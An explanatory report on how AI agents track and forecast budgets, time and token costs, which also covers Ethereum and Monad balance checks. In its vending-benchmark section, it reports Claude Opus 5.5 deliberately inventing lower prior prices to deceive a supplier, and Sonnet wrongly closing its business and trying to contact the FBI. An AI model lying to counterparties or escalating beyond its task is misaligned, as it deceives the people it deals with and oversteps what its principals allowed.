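| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
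| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Andon Labs finds that the best models now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the original test, less than two years earlier, every model stopped selling, on average, before its run ended.

Agents still lose track of individual figures. Andon Labs says that "models misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Some false figures were deliberate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged it those amounts. The agent needed an accurate record of the real prices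 to produce the false ones, though someone who saw only the email might have blamed poor memory.

A low score can also reflect problems other than poor accounting. Fable 5.2 came twelfth, and 新智元 lists weak memory as one of several reasons. The model also suspected that it was in a test, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained so poorly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, nearly four times the best model's balance. Losing track of figures may explain some of that gap, but better prices and larger orders could account for much of it. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending benchmark, says more generally that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

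The scores also leave out the agent's internal budget. A year's run cost about $810 in model fees for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would leave almost equal amounts, $14,705 for Astra and $14,324 for Sol.

### Five sub-agents and one quota

A quota that refills is harder to follow than a total, because the amount available changes even when the agent does nothing. Many services manage this with a rule called the token bucket. The "tokens" here are permits to make a call and have nothing to do with text or cryptocurrency. The bucket holds up to b permits and refills at r permits per second. If it held L permits after the last call, then after a further Δt seconds it holds

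available = min(b, L + r × Δt)

Each call takes one permit from a bucket that holds at most b permits and refills at r permits per second. The service refuses calls when the bucket is empty, so at most b + r × T calls can succeed in any period of T seconds.

Suppose a main agent divides a job among five sub-agents. Each sub-agent has a limit of 20 calls a minute and spaces its calls evenly. They share an account that allows 60 calls a minute, with a bucket that holds 60 permits and refills at one permit per second.

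Every sub-agent keeps to its own limit, but together they make 100 calls a minute, while their shared bucket gains only 60 permits a minute. The bucket starts full and is empty after 90 seconds. From then on, the service can accept only 60 of every 100 calls. A developer who tested the system for one minute would see all 100 calls succeed and might conclude that the limits were fine.

Each sub-agent remembers and adds correctly but lacks information about what the others are using, so a better memory or a calculator wouldn't help. The developer could limit each sub-agent to 12 calls a minute, which guarantees that the total stays within 60 but wastes capacity whenever one of them is idle. A shared counter is more flexible, provided that each sub-agent reserves a permit before it calls.

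### Why retries can make things worse

Most software responds to a refused call by trying again. In the example, each sub-agent would make a call every three seconds if unrestricted, but the bucket supplies one permit per second for all five, so each can succeed only once every five seconds. If a sub-agent waits for each call to succeed before moving on and retries once a second, it will typically try three, four and five seconds after its last success, and succeed on the third attempt. Together, the five make 180 attempts a minute for 60 successful calls. If they retried ten times a second, they would make 1,260 attempts a minute, and still only 60 would succeed.

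Those extra attempts may do more than waste effort:

- If the refusal goes back to the model, which then decides to try again, each retry is another step and uses more of the internal budget.
- Some services count refused calls towards the limit. If all five sub-agents are stuck and retrying once a second, they make 300 attempts a minute. A service that allows 60 in any one-minute period, and counts every attempt, would go on refusing them until they slowed down.

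The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the software doubles the wait after every refusal. With waits of one, two, four and eight seconds, it retries four times in 15 seconds, compared with 15 times if it retried every second. Software usually also adds a small random delay so that sub-agents refused at the same moment don't all retry at once.

Backoff reduces the number of wasted attempts, but it doesn't increase the quota. The sub-agents still need to make 100 calls a minute and are allowed only 60, so an hour's worth of calls takes at least 100 minutes once the bucket's initial supply is used up. If the job has to finish within the hour, the main agent needs to cut some of the work or get a higher limit.

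Backoff also can't help with a permanent failure, such as the damaged record that the accounting agent in the previous section kept trying to repair. In such cases, the software needs to limit the number of attempts. A call refused for exceeding a rate limit normally has no effect, but a purchase call that times out may have gone through, and an agent that repeats it could pay twice.

### Deadlines without a clock

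A model gets information about time only from its input, such as a timestamp or the output of a clock tool. Without these, its input is the same whether the last tool call took two seconds or twelve minutes.

The length of a conversation is a poor measure of elapsed time. A twelve-minute software test may return a single line, while a two-second search returns 10,000 tokens. An agent with an hour to fix a program could use up the whole hour by running that test five times, but it would see only a short conversation with five brief results.

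Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents take elapsed time into account. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a follow-up question, which the agent could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again. A stock price goes out of date within minutes, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. The researchers gave each of 1,864 conversations a short, a medium and a long gap before the last question, and asked people which response they would prefer. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly favoured one.

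The score was the average of how often the agent called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it held back when they didn't. Random guessing scores 50%, and agents without timestamps scored close to that, mostly because they lacked information. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so the model can't tell a short gap from a long one.

Cheng and colleagues found that no model scored above 65% even when timestamps supplied the missing information, and that changing the instructions did little for most models. So giving an agent a clock isn't enough, since it also has to judge what the elapsed time means for the figures it already has. Arithmetic errors and lost memory seem unlikely explanations, because the test required no difficult arithmetic and the models still had the full conversation. The paper dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

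This experiment measures whether agents notice stale information, not whether they finish on time. The two are related, because an agent that trusts an hour-old bank balance may overspend. To meet a deadline, however, an agent also has to satisfy a version of the budget inequality:

time now + duration of the next step + time needed afterwards ≤ deadline

An agent with a clock can tell how much time is left before a deadline, but it also needs to estimate how long the remaining steps will take, which is a separate difficulty. Suppose it is 2:48, the deadline is 3:00, and the agent wants to run a twelve-minute test before a three-minute upload. It would finish at 3:03, so it has to skip the test or upload an untested version first. An agent also usually reads the clock only between steps. If a tool runs for longer than expected, the deadline can pass before the model gets another turn, so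 the software that runs the tool needs its own time limit.

An agent can also stop much too early, as Sonnet did in the shortest of its original Vending-Bench runs. The rules ended a run if the agent failed to pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. Sonnet took this to mean ten days without a sale, decided that failure was imminent, and announced after about 18 simulated days that it was closing the business. When the fee kept being deducted from its account, it tried to contact the FBI. A better clock would not have helped, because the deadline Sonnet was tracking didn't exist. The continuing charges were evidence that it could still pay the fee and so still had time to stock the machine.

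## Can agents predict what a task will cost?

Agents can roughly tell which tasks will use more resources, but they usually underestimate how much. When a run is going to fail, they tend not to notice until most of the budget is gone. This makes the budget inequality from the first section less reliable, because it depends on an estimate of R_t, the resources the remaining work will need. An agent that sets R_t too low keeps too small a reserve, even if it has tracked its past use perfectly.

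### Why the second half of a task costs more than the first

The rereading described in the first section is one reason why token costs are hard to guess. Suppose an agent starts with a fixed prompt of s tokens, and each step adds d tokens of model output and tool results. Step k then reads s + (k − 1)d tokens, and a task of T steps reads

Ts + dT(T − 1)/2

With s = 5,000 and d = 2,000, the model reads 2.7 million tokens in 50 steps and 10.4 million in 100. The second 50 steps add 7.7 million, almost three times as many as the first 50.

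An agent that counted only new text would expect to use about 200,000 tokens over 100 steps, roughly a fiftieth of the true figure. If it allowed for rereading but expected 80 steps, it would forecast 6.7 million tokens, so underestimating the steps by 20% would make it underestimate the tokens by 35%. An agent that correctly predicts the average number of steps can still underestimate the average number of tokens. If a task is equally likely to take 50 steps or 150, it takes 100 steps on average but uses an average of 12.9 million tokens, which is more than a 100-step task uses.

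The token count also depends on when the agent adds text. If it opens a 10,000-token file at step 5 of 100, the model rereads the file 95 times, which adds 950,000 tokens. Opening the same file at step 95 adds only 50,000. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule. If a stretch of work adds g tokens to the conversation and n more model calls follow, those calls read n × g extra tokens. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how much text the agent will add and how many model calls will follow.

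Benchmarks can understate this problem. In the coding-benchmark runs analysed in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), agents make a median of 42 model calls and add about 350 tokens per step. In everyday use of Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the median call contains 136,000 tokens.

Much of that text can come from earlier tasks. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The amount of stored text that the model reread per call grew 5.3-fold over a session, from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. The same request can therefore cost several times as much late in a session as in a fresh one. The number of turns, the position in the session and the choice of model together explained 89% of the variation in token use between tasks, while the type of task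 alone explained 6%. (A forecaster doesn't know the number of turns in advance, so this is less helpful than it sounds.)

Vartziotis and colleagues also found that the main agent's log recorded only the last model call of each sub-agent, which understated the sub-agents' tokens tenfold. An agent that relied on this log would start its forecast with the wrong figure for C, its past spending.

### What caching changes

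Providers can cache the work of processing a conversation and charge less when the model reads the same text again. This lowers the price of rereading but not the number of tokens. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer's use of Claude for 28 days. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input tokens and cut the bill by 88.6%. For Claude Opus 4.8, new input cost $5 per million tokens and cached input cost $0.50.

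At those prices, and leaving out output and any charge for storing text, the example above works out as follows:

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 million | $13.50 | $1.80 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $52.00 | $6.10 |

Caching makes the 100-step run far cheaper, but doubling the number of steps still multiplies the cost by 3.4. An agent with a token budget must also account for whether cached tokens count towards that budget. If they do, a cheap run could exceed it many times over.

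The main source of cost depends on the model's prices and the length of the run. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* tracks a coding conversation that cost $12.93. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the conversation reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* prices a 100-turn session at $21.34 on Claude Opus 5 and $36.20 on GPT-5.6 Sol, with cached reads making up 76% and 82% of the cost. However, Smékal's *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost in 2,700 runs with Kimi K3. These runs were much shorter, with a median of 12 to 38 turns depending on the task, so there was less history to reread.

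Cached text also expires. *TraceLab* (2026) describes a session in which the user was inactive for ten minutes and the model then had to reprocess a large part of the conversation. Even if the agent had predicted its own work perfectly, it could still have been wrong about the bill.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared agents' forecasts with their actual token use. They ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Separately, they asked each model to forecast how many tokens a repair would use. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests first, but had to give its estimate without fixing the problem. Each model made three forecasts per problem.

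The best correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. The best for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Even at 0.39, a straight-line fit to the forecasts would explain only about 15% of the variation in use. That might be enough to flag some expensive jobs for approval, but not to set a budget for an individual job.

All eight models also underestimated their token use, especially for input tokens. Their forecasts stayed small even when actual use ran into the millions. The forecasts may not have accounted for how quickly rereading adds up, but that wouldn't explain why they were also too low for output tokens, since a model doesn't write its earlier output again at every step. They may also have allowed for too few failed attempts.

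The instructions included a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the models' answers. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the example on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that could still follow the instructions. The forecasts became even lower, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had improved the forecasts rather than caused the underestimates.

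For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, forecasting a task's cost was more than twice as expensive as doing the task, which defeats the purpose. The forecast cost about a third as much as the task for Sonnet 4.5 and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

The benchmark includes human experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem, but these too matched the agents' token use only loosely. Agents used more tokens on about 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes than on the average problem rated at over an hour.

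### The same task at twice the price

Even a perfect forecaster could not remove all of this uncertainty, because an agent can take a different route each time it attempts a task. Bai and colleagues found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. That figure, which other papers often repeat, is an extreme. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

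Smékal's results support the smaller number. When he repeated identical runs, the typical spread was a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs would fall between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical cost, and the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. This is close to the twofold difference that Bai and colleagues measured. Budgeting 30 times the expected cost for every coding task is therefore far too cautious, but allowing only an extra 10% will often be too little.

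Higher spending did not reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second-cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often. This doesn't prove that repetition caused the failures. An agent may reopen a file because its first repair didn't work, and forbidding it to look again could make things worse.

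The models also differed in how many tokens they used on problems they couldn't solve. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and none of them solved 100 others. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. Forecasting token use more accurately at the start wouldn't have saved either model many tokens unless it also stopped early on problems it couldn't solve.

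### Forecasts partway through

An agent learns a lot once it starts work, so a later forecast should be better. Lin and colleagues, whose paper *BAGEN* introduced the distinction between internal and external budgets, tested this in three stages:

1. The agent carries out a task with no budget constraint, and the researchers record each step, its cost and the result.
2. For every step except the last, they show the same model the history up to that point and a summary of what it has used so far.
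3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound for what the run will still use, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the run can't succeed within the budget. The researchers compare the answer with what happened next in the recording.

Replaying the run keeps the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the task. It also prevents the forecast from affecting what the agent does next.

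Lin and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on an 8×8 grid, with a budget of 2,500 tokens. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- **Search-R1** asks questions that may need several searches, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench** asks the agent to repair software, in at most 160 turns.
- **Warehouse** is the simulation mentioned in the first section. It uses 22 weeks of real sales data from a US electronics distributor.

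The token budgets count only new text, not rereading. A model could therefore forecast well here and still badly underestimate its bill.

### How the scoring works

For a run that succeeded, let R be what it actually went on to use, and let the model's forecast run from L to H. The score is

score = 1 − (H − L)/R if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

Any negative result counts as 0. Suppose the run went on to use 1,000 tokens:

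| Forecast | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 900 to 1,200 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 500 to 1,500 | Yes | 0 |
| 700 to 950 | No | 0 |
| "Impossible" | No interval given | 0 |

The rule rightly denies credit for a forecast of one to a million tokens, but it also rewards overconfidence. Suppose the remaining use is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. On average, a forecast of 500 to 1,500 would score 0.09 despite always being right, while a forecast of 1,000 to 1,500 would score 0.30 despite being wrong half the time. Someone setting a reserve would want the first forecast, because its upper end is never too low.

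Lin and colleagues also report how often the intervals contained the true figure, which is easier to interpret. They asked the models for the tightest interval that would still contain the true figure, but didn't set a target hit rate such as 90%. A hit rate of 45% is therefore poor for planning, but it doesn't show that a model missed a set target.

### What the five models got wrong

| Model | SWE-bench tasks solved | Correct intervals, SWE-bench | Correct intervals, Warehouse |
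|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

When the intervals missed, they were usually too low for all five models on all four kinds of task. Weaker models tended to underestimate more than stronger ones. The growth formula can't explain the error, because the token budgets leave out rereading. The models seem to underestimate how often the remaining work will run into problems.

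The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that ended in failure, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts turned sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when there was little of the budget left to save.

Seeing more of the run didn't always improve the models' predictions. Lin and colleagues scored the models' verdicts on whether a run would succeed, giving equal weight to "feasible" and "impossible". Gemini's score on Sokoban was 22 points higher over the whole run than on its first forecast, but Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower. In Warehouse, they compared the models with a simple rule that assumes the agent will keep using resources at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage use better than the rule did, but the rule often predicted spending just as well.

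Being good at a task seems to be only loosely related to forecasting its cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one place as linking task success to accurate intervals and in another as linking it to correct verdicts on feasibility. They also say it covers 20 combinations of model and task, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15. Calculating the correlation between task success and accurate intervals from those 15 published results gives about 0.44. With so few points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. This is a good reason not to assume that a capable agent can budget, but it doesn't establish that the two abilities are separate.

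The test setup also limited how much the models could reason. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off, the other models used low reasoning settings, and no reply could exceed 800 tokens. In the running-sum experiments described earlier, reasoning before each answer removed most of the errors. It may help less here, since predicting future work isn't arithmetic, but these results probably understate what a current model could do with more reasoning.

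### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible". This rule would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and reduced the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | Forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
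| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

These are savings on failed runs only. If failed runs use 40% of all tokens, saving half of that reduces the total by 20%.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In Warehouse, the rule would have saved 91% of the tokens in GPT-5.2's failed runs. But the model also gave 176 false alarms in the 64 runs that were on course to succeed. With about ten forecasts per run, those false alarms must have been spread over at least a quarter of the 64 runs, and the rule would have ended each of them early. Warehouse is also an unusual test because the researchers chose the targets and budgets so that exactly half the cases would fail.

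The coding results are more encouraging. No model gave a false alarm on SWE-bench, and the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen to 51% for Gemini. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs, so a few long ones could change these percentages considerably. On Search-R1, the rule saved almost nothing for four of the five models, mostly because the runs ended after a few turns.

These figures don't subtract the cost of requesting the forecasts. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, requesting a forecast after every step would add 10.4 million input tokens, mostly at the cached price. Requesting one every ten steps would add only about a million, but could delay noticing a failure by up to nine steps.

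Even an accurate prediction of failure is not always a reason to stop. An agent should continue if

chance of success × value of success > remaining cost

If a software repair is worth $50 and finishing the attempt would cost $2, it makes sense to continue whenever the chance of success is above 4%. An agent that stops as soon as failure looks likely would abandon many attempts worth making. A yes-or-no answer doesn't contain enough information for this decision, so a more useful agent would report a probability. (The exception is a hard budget that the remaining work can't fit within, since the chance of success is then zero.)

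### Could anyone have known sooner?

Late alarms might mean that models miss the warning signs, or that there are few signs to detect. The replay method can't distinguish these explanations because it marks every moment of a failed run as "impossible", including early moments from which a second attempt might have succeeded.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied this using 147,002 recorded coding runs, including many attempts at the same problems. They trained several monitors to predict failure from the early part of a run. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, the monitors picked the successful one about 50% of the time after 20,000 tokens, no better than chance. By 60,000 tokens, accuracy rose to 56% on the main dataset, but only 23% of the runs were still going. The monitors did somewhat better at comparing runs on different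 problems, which suggests that the early steps are a better indication of how hard a problem is than of how well an attempt is going.

So some of the lateness may be unavoidable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these monitors relied on counts of actions, short pieces of text or a small language model. A leading model with access to its whole history might detect a mistake that they missed.

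The same study tested what happens if an agent abandons an attempt after 20,000 tokens and starts again. With 75,000 tokens in total, the new attempt has only 55,000 left and has to rediscover everything the first one learned. On the main dataset, agents that kept going solved 46.2% of problems, compared with 41.5% when a monitor decided which attempts to restart. Continuing also did better on the other three datasets. A user who wants one particular problem solved within a fixed budget is therefore usually better off letting the agent continue. This is consistent with the savings that Lin and colleagues found, because under their rule the agent gives up on the task and the rest of the budget goes unspent.

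When a task is impossible from the outset, it is easier to blame the agent for realising this late. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised that a planning problem was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at such problems. They wrongly declared a problem unsolvable in just one of 1,440 attempts. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that agents used two to five times as many tokens when they failed at an infeasible task as when they stopped early. Newer models can do much better when they can check prices first, as GPT-5.6 did in the travel benchmark described earlier.

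### How much margin to leave

In the closest later test, Ouyang and colleagues also found agents overconfident in forecasting token use. They collected 11,712 runs by six models on coding, search and question-answering tasks. They asked agents for a range that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time, a target the earlier experiment lacked. On 48 tasks that they ran repeatedly, they compared the agents' ranges with those of a small statistical model trained on past runs.

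| Time of forecast | Agents' ranges that were right | Trained predictor's ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| During the task | 77.0% | 91.2% |

The agents' ranges were too narrow. Before the task, they averaged 354,000 tokens wide, compared with 752,000 for the trained predictor's. Unlike the models in the replay experiment, these agents improved substantially once they had started work, although the two studies used different models and measures.

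A separate predictor doesn't remove the uncertainty at the start of a task. Across all the tasks and models, its single best guess before a task was about 2% worse on average than that of the strongest competing method. During the task, its error was 28% lower. This suggests that agents' early forecasts are poor partly because the information that determines the cost may not exist until the agent begins, and not only because agents lack self-knowledge. The predictor also needs training on similar tasks. On an unfamiliar type of task, its errors were 31–47% larger than the agents' own, but after training on 20 examples they were 15–18% smaller.

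A trial run can also supply that experience. Smékal ran a task once at a low reasoning setting, for about 11 cents, and used the result to predict what it would cost with other instructions and reasoning settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial, and the correlation between predicted and actual cost rose from 0.08 to 0.72. But he tested only five coding tasks, and the trial was a complete attempt that usually solved the problem. The method is therefore better suited to jobs a company will repeat often than to one-off jobs. To cover the actual cost in 90% of cases, Smékal also had to multiply the prediction by 1.9, so a $10 forecast would call for a $19 budget.

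## How do blockchains account for a sequence of transactions?

Blockchains avoid much of the forecasting problem by making whoever pays for a computation set a maximum in advance. Ethereum checks that the payer can afford that maximum, counts what each operation uses, and stops the program if it would exceed the maximum. This protects the network well against unpaid work, but it does less for a user whose plan takes several transactions, because most of the rules apply to one transaction at a time.

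A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances shared by many computers, called nodes. A transaction is a signed instruction to change that record by making a payment or running a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. Validators group transactions into blocks, and every node runs each block's transactions in order. Ethereum's currency is ether (ETH), and a gwei is a billionth of an ETH.

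### From the gas limit to the refund

Gas measures the computation a transaction uses. The Ethereum project's *Gas and fees* gives the fee as

fee = gas used × (base fee + priority fee)

The protocol sets the base fee, and the sender adds the priority fee as a tip for the validator. A plain transfer of ETH uses 21,000 gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei per unit of gas, the transfer costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH.

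The sender also chooses a gas limit, the most gas the transaction may use, and a maximum fee for each unit of gas. Before the transaction can run, the account must hold enough for the worst case:

balance ≥ amount sent + gas limit × maximum fee per gas

Suppose a user sends 0.1 ETH to a contract with a gas limit of 200,000 and a maximum fee of 20 gwei per unit of gas. The account must hold at least 0.104 ETH, which covers the transfer and the maximum possible fee of 0.004 ETH. If the contract then uses 120,000 gas at an actual price of 12 gwei, the fee is 0.00144 ETH and the user keeps the remaining 0.00256 ETH. Even the smallest shortfall in the required balance makes the transaction invalid. Ethereum's *test_insufficient_balance_blob_tx()*, an official test for transactions that carry extra data, gives an account one unit less than the worst-case cost and requires nodes to reject the whole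 block.

Once the transaction starts, a meter deducts the cost of every operation. *Gas and fees* follows a small program that stores the number 42. The transaction uses 21,000 gas before any code runs. Putting a value into short-term memory costs 3 gas, while writing one to permanent storage costs 22,100. The total comes to a little over 43,100, so the outcome depends on the limit the sender chose:

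| Gas limit | Outcome | Gas charged |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Nodes reject the transaction before it enters a block | 0 |
| 40,000 | The gas runs out at the storage write, and Ethereum undoes all changes | 40,000 |
| 50,000 | The program succeeds, and the sender keeps the rest | About 43,100 |

The failed run costs about 93% as much as the successful one and achieves nothing. Undoing a transaction's effects in this way is called a revert. A contract can also be programmed to revert under certain conditions, such as when a price has moved too far. The sender then pays for the work done up to that point and gets the unused gas back.

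*Why did I pay gas fees for a failed transaction?*, a help page from the wallet provider MetaMask, explains that the fee pays for computation, which validators carry out whether or not the transaction succeeds. If failed transactions were free, anyone could make every node run endless loops.

Even with the up-front check, validators still do some unpaid work. They can charge only for transactions that enter a block. *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks In Ethereum*, by Yaish, Qin and colleagues, points out that validators may have to run a contract to find out whether a transaction can go in. An attacker can therefore write transactions that take a lot of work to check but never enter a block, and so never pay.

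### Three transfers from one ETH

Suppose an account holds 1 ETH, and its owner signs three transfers of 0.4 ETH, each with a 0.001 ETH fee. Each transfer needs 0.401 ETH, so each passes when a node compares it with the full balance.

| Transfer | Needs | Balance when its turn comes | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.401 ETH | 1.000 ETH | 0.599 ETH |
| Second | 0.401 ETH | 0.599 ETH | 0.198 ETH |
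| Third | 0.401 ETH | 0.198 ETH | Cannot run |

The order can't change because each transaction carries a nonce, a number that counts up from the account's first transaction. The account is 0.203 ETH short for the third transfer, which fails the balance check before it can enter a block. The transfer therefore doesn't revert, and the owner pays no fee for it. The owner still has 0.198 ETH, and one recipient is unpaid.

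The result is different if the account sends a token other than ETH, because Ethereum's up-front check covers only ETH and each token's contract keeps its own list of balances. If the owner has 1,000 tokens and signs three transfers of 400, all three can enter a block. The third reverts when it runs because only 200 tokens are left, and this time the owner pays a fee for the failed transfer.

### Why nodes used to accept the third transfer

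Transactions wait in a pool on each node until a validator picks them. *DETER* (Li, Wang and Tang, 2021) tested the pools of the four programs, or clients, that then ran Ethereum's main network. All four, including Geth, which ran on 83% of nodes, accepted latent overdrafts, meaning transactions that the account can afford when they arrive but not when their turn comes.

The clients' leniency made sense because somebody might pay the account before the third transfer's turn, and the miners, who did the job that validators do now, could then collect the transfer's fee. A pool has no way to predict whether that payment will arrive.

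An attacker could exploit this leniency because a pool has limited space, 5,120 transactions by default in Geth, and drops the lowest bidders when it is full. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends thousands of transactions from one account. Each offers a very high fee and spends almost the whole balance.
2. The pool compares each with the full balance, accepts it and drops somebody else's transaction to make room.
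3. When a miner comes to include them, only the first can pay. The rest are worthless, but the other users' transactions are already gone.

Li and colleagues estimated the attack's cost at 0.021 ETH per block, the price of a single transfer at the very high fee they assumed. Filling a block with spam and paying the fees for all of it would have cost 12.5 ETH, about 600 times as much. Two of the clients, Parity and Nethermind, limited each account to 81 and 17 waiting transactions, respectively. The attacker then needed many accounts, which raised the cost to 2.1 and 1.28 ETH but didn't stop the attack.

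The researchers also replayed real transactions to see how much a fix would cost miners. A strict rule on which transactions could enter the pool cut miners' revenue by 3.56%. A narrower rule, which refused a doubtful transaction only if it would displace a valid one, left revenue almost unchanged. But most of the extra transactions the strict rule refused had arrived out of order, ahead of an earlier one from the same account, so refusing only overdrafts would probably have cost miners much less than 3.56%.

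### The cumulative check in Geth

Geth tightened its rules for accepting transactions after an attack on Goerli, an Ethereum test network, in March 2023. Geth's *Goerli TX DOS post-mortem* describes a sudden jump in processor use on every Geth node. A developer suspected that a flood of transactions was churning the transaction pools, so he tested a change that he and a colleague had already written. The change rejected transactions that would overspend the sender's balance, as well as out-of-order transactions that would push out valid ones. The node with the change began refusing large numbers of transactions, and its processor, memory and disk use fell. Because both rules were added together, this doesn't show how much the overspending check helped. Geth's *go-ethereum v1.11.4*, the security release that followed, includes the change and credits outside researchers for the new checks.

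The validation code in go-ethereum (2023), as Geth is formally known, now makes two comparisons:

cost of the new transaction ≤ balance

cost of those already waiting + cost of the new transaction ≤ balance

The third transfer passes a per-step check because 0.401 is less than 1, but it fails a cumulative check because the total for all three transfers is 0.802 + 0.401 = 1.203, which is more than 1.

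The code also handles replacements. A user whose transaction is stuck can send another with the same nonce and a higher fee, and only one of the two will run. Suppose the first two transfers are waiting and the owner raises the fee on the second from 0.001 to 0.002 ETH. Geth adds only the difference, for a total of 0.803 ETH. If it added the full amount of the replacement, it would count the second transfer twice, reach 1.204 ETH and wrongly refuse the replacement. Software that tracks an agent's spending needs to make the same distinction when the agent retries a purchase, because the retry may replace the earlier attempt or add to it.

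The cumulative check can also reject sequences that would have worked. It uses worst-case costs, so an account holding 1 ETH can't queue two transfers of 0.498 ETH with maximum fees of 0.004 ETH each. The worst-case total is 1.004 ETH, even if the actual fees would have been 0.001 ETH each and the total 0.998 ETH. The check also ignores expected income. If a user's first transaction sells tokens for ETH and the second spends that ETH, Geth may reject the second until the first has executed.

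The check is also a policy of each node's pool, not a rule of Ethereum itself. A node can count only the transactions it has received, and an account's owner could send different ones to different nodes. Ethereum finally prevents overspending by checking the account's balance when each transaction runs, but by then the owner may already have told several people to expect payment.

### A reserve that covers only fees

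Monad, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts, builds a reserve into its protocol. Its nodes agree on a block's contents before they run the transactions, so they have to use a balance from three blocks earlier to check whether an account can pay. An account that held 110 MON, Monad's currency, three blocks ago may have spent it all since.

Monad's *Reserve Balance* describes two rules that deal with this stale balance. When nodes decide what may enter a block, they add up the fees of all the account's transactions from the last few blocks and require that

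total fees ≤ the smaller of 10 MON and the last known balance

When Monad's nodes run transactions they have already accepted, they revert any payment that would take the sender's account below 10 MON. This helps keep enough in the account to pay fees. Monad reports a computer-checked proof that every accepted transaction's fee can be paid.

If Monad applied this rule strictly, people could never spend their last 10 MON. It therefore lets an ordinary account make a payment that takes it below the reserve if the account has sent nothing else in the past three blocks, or about 1.2 seconds. Nodes then count that payment when they work out how much the account has left for fees.

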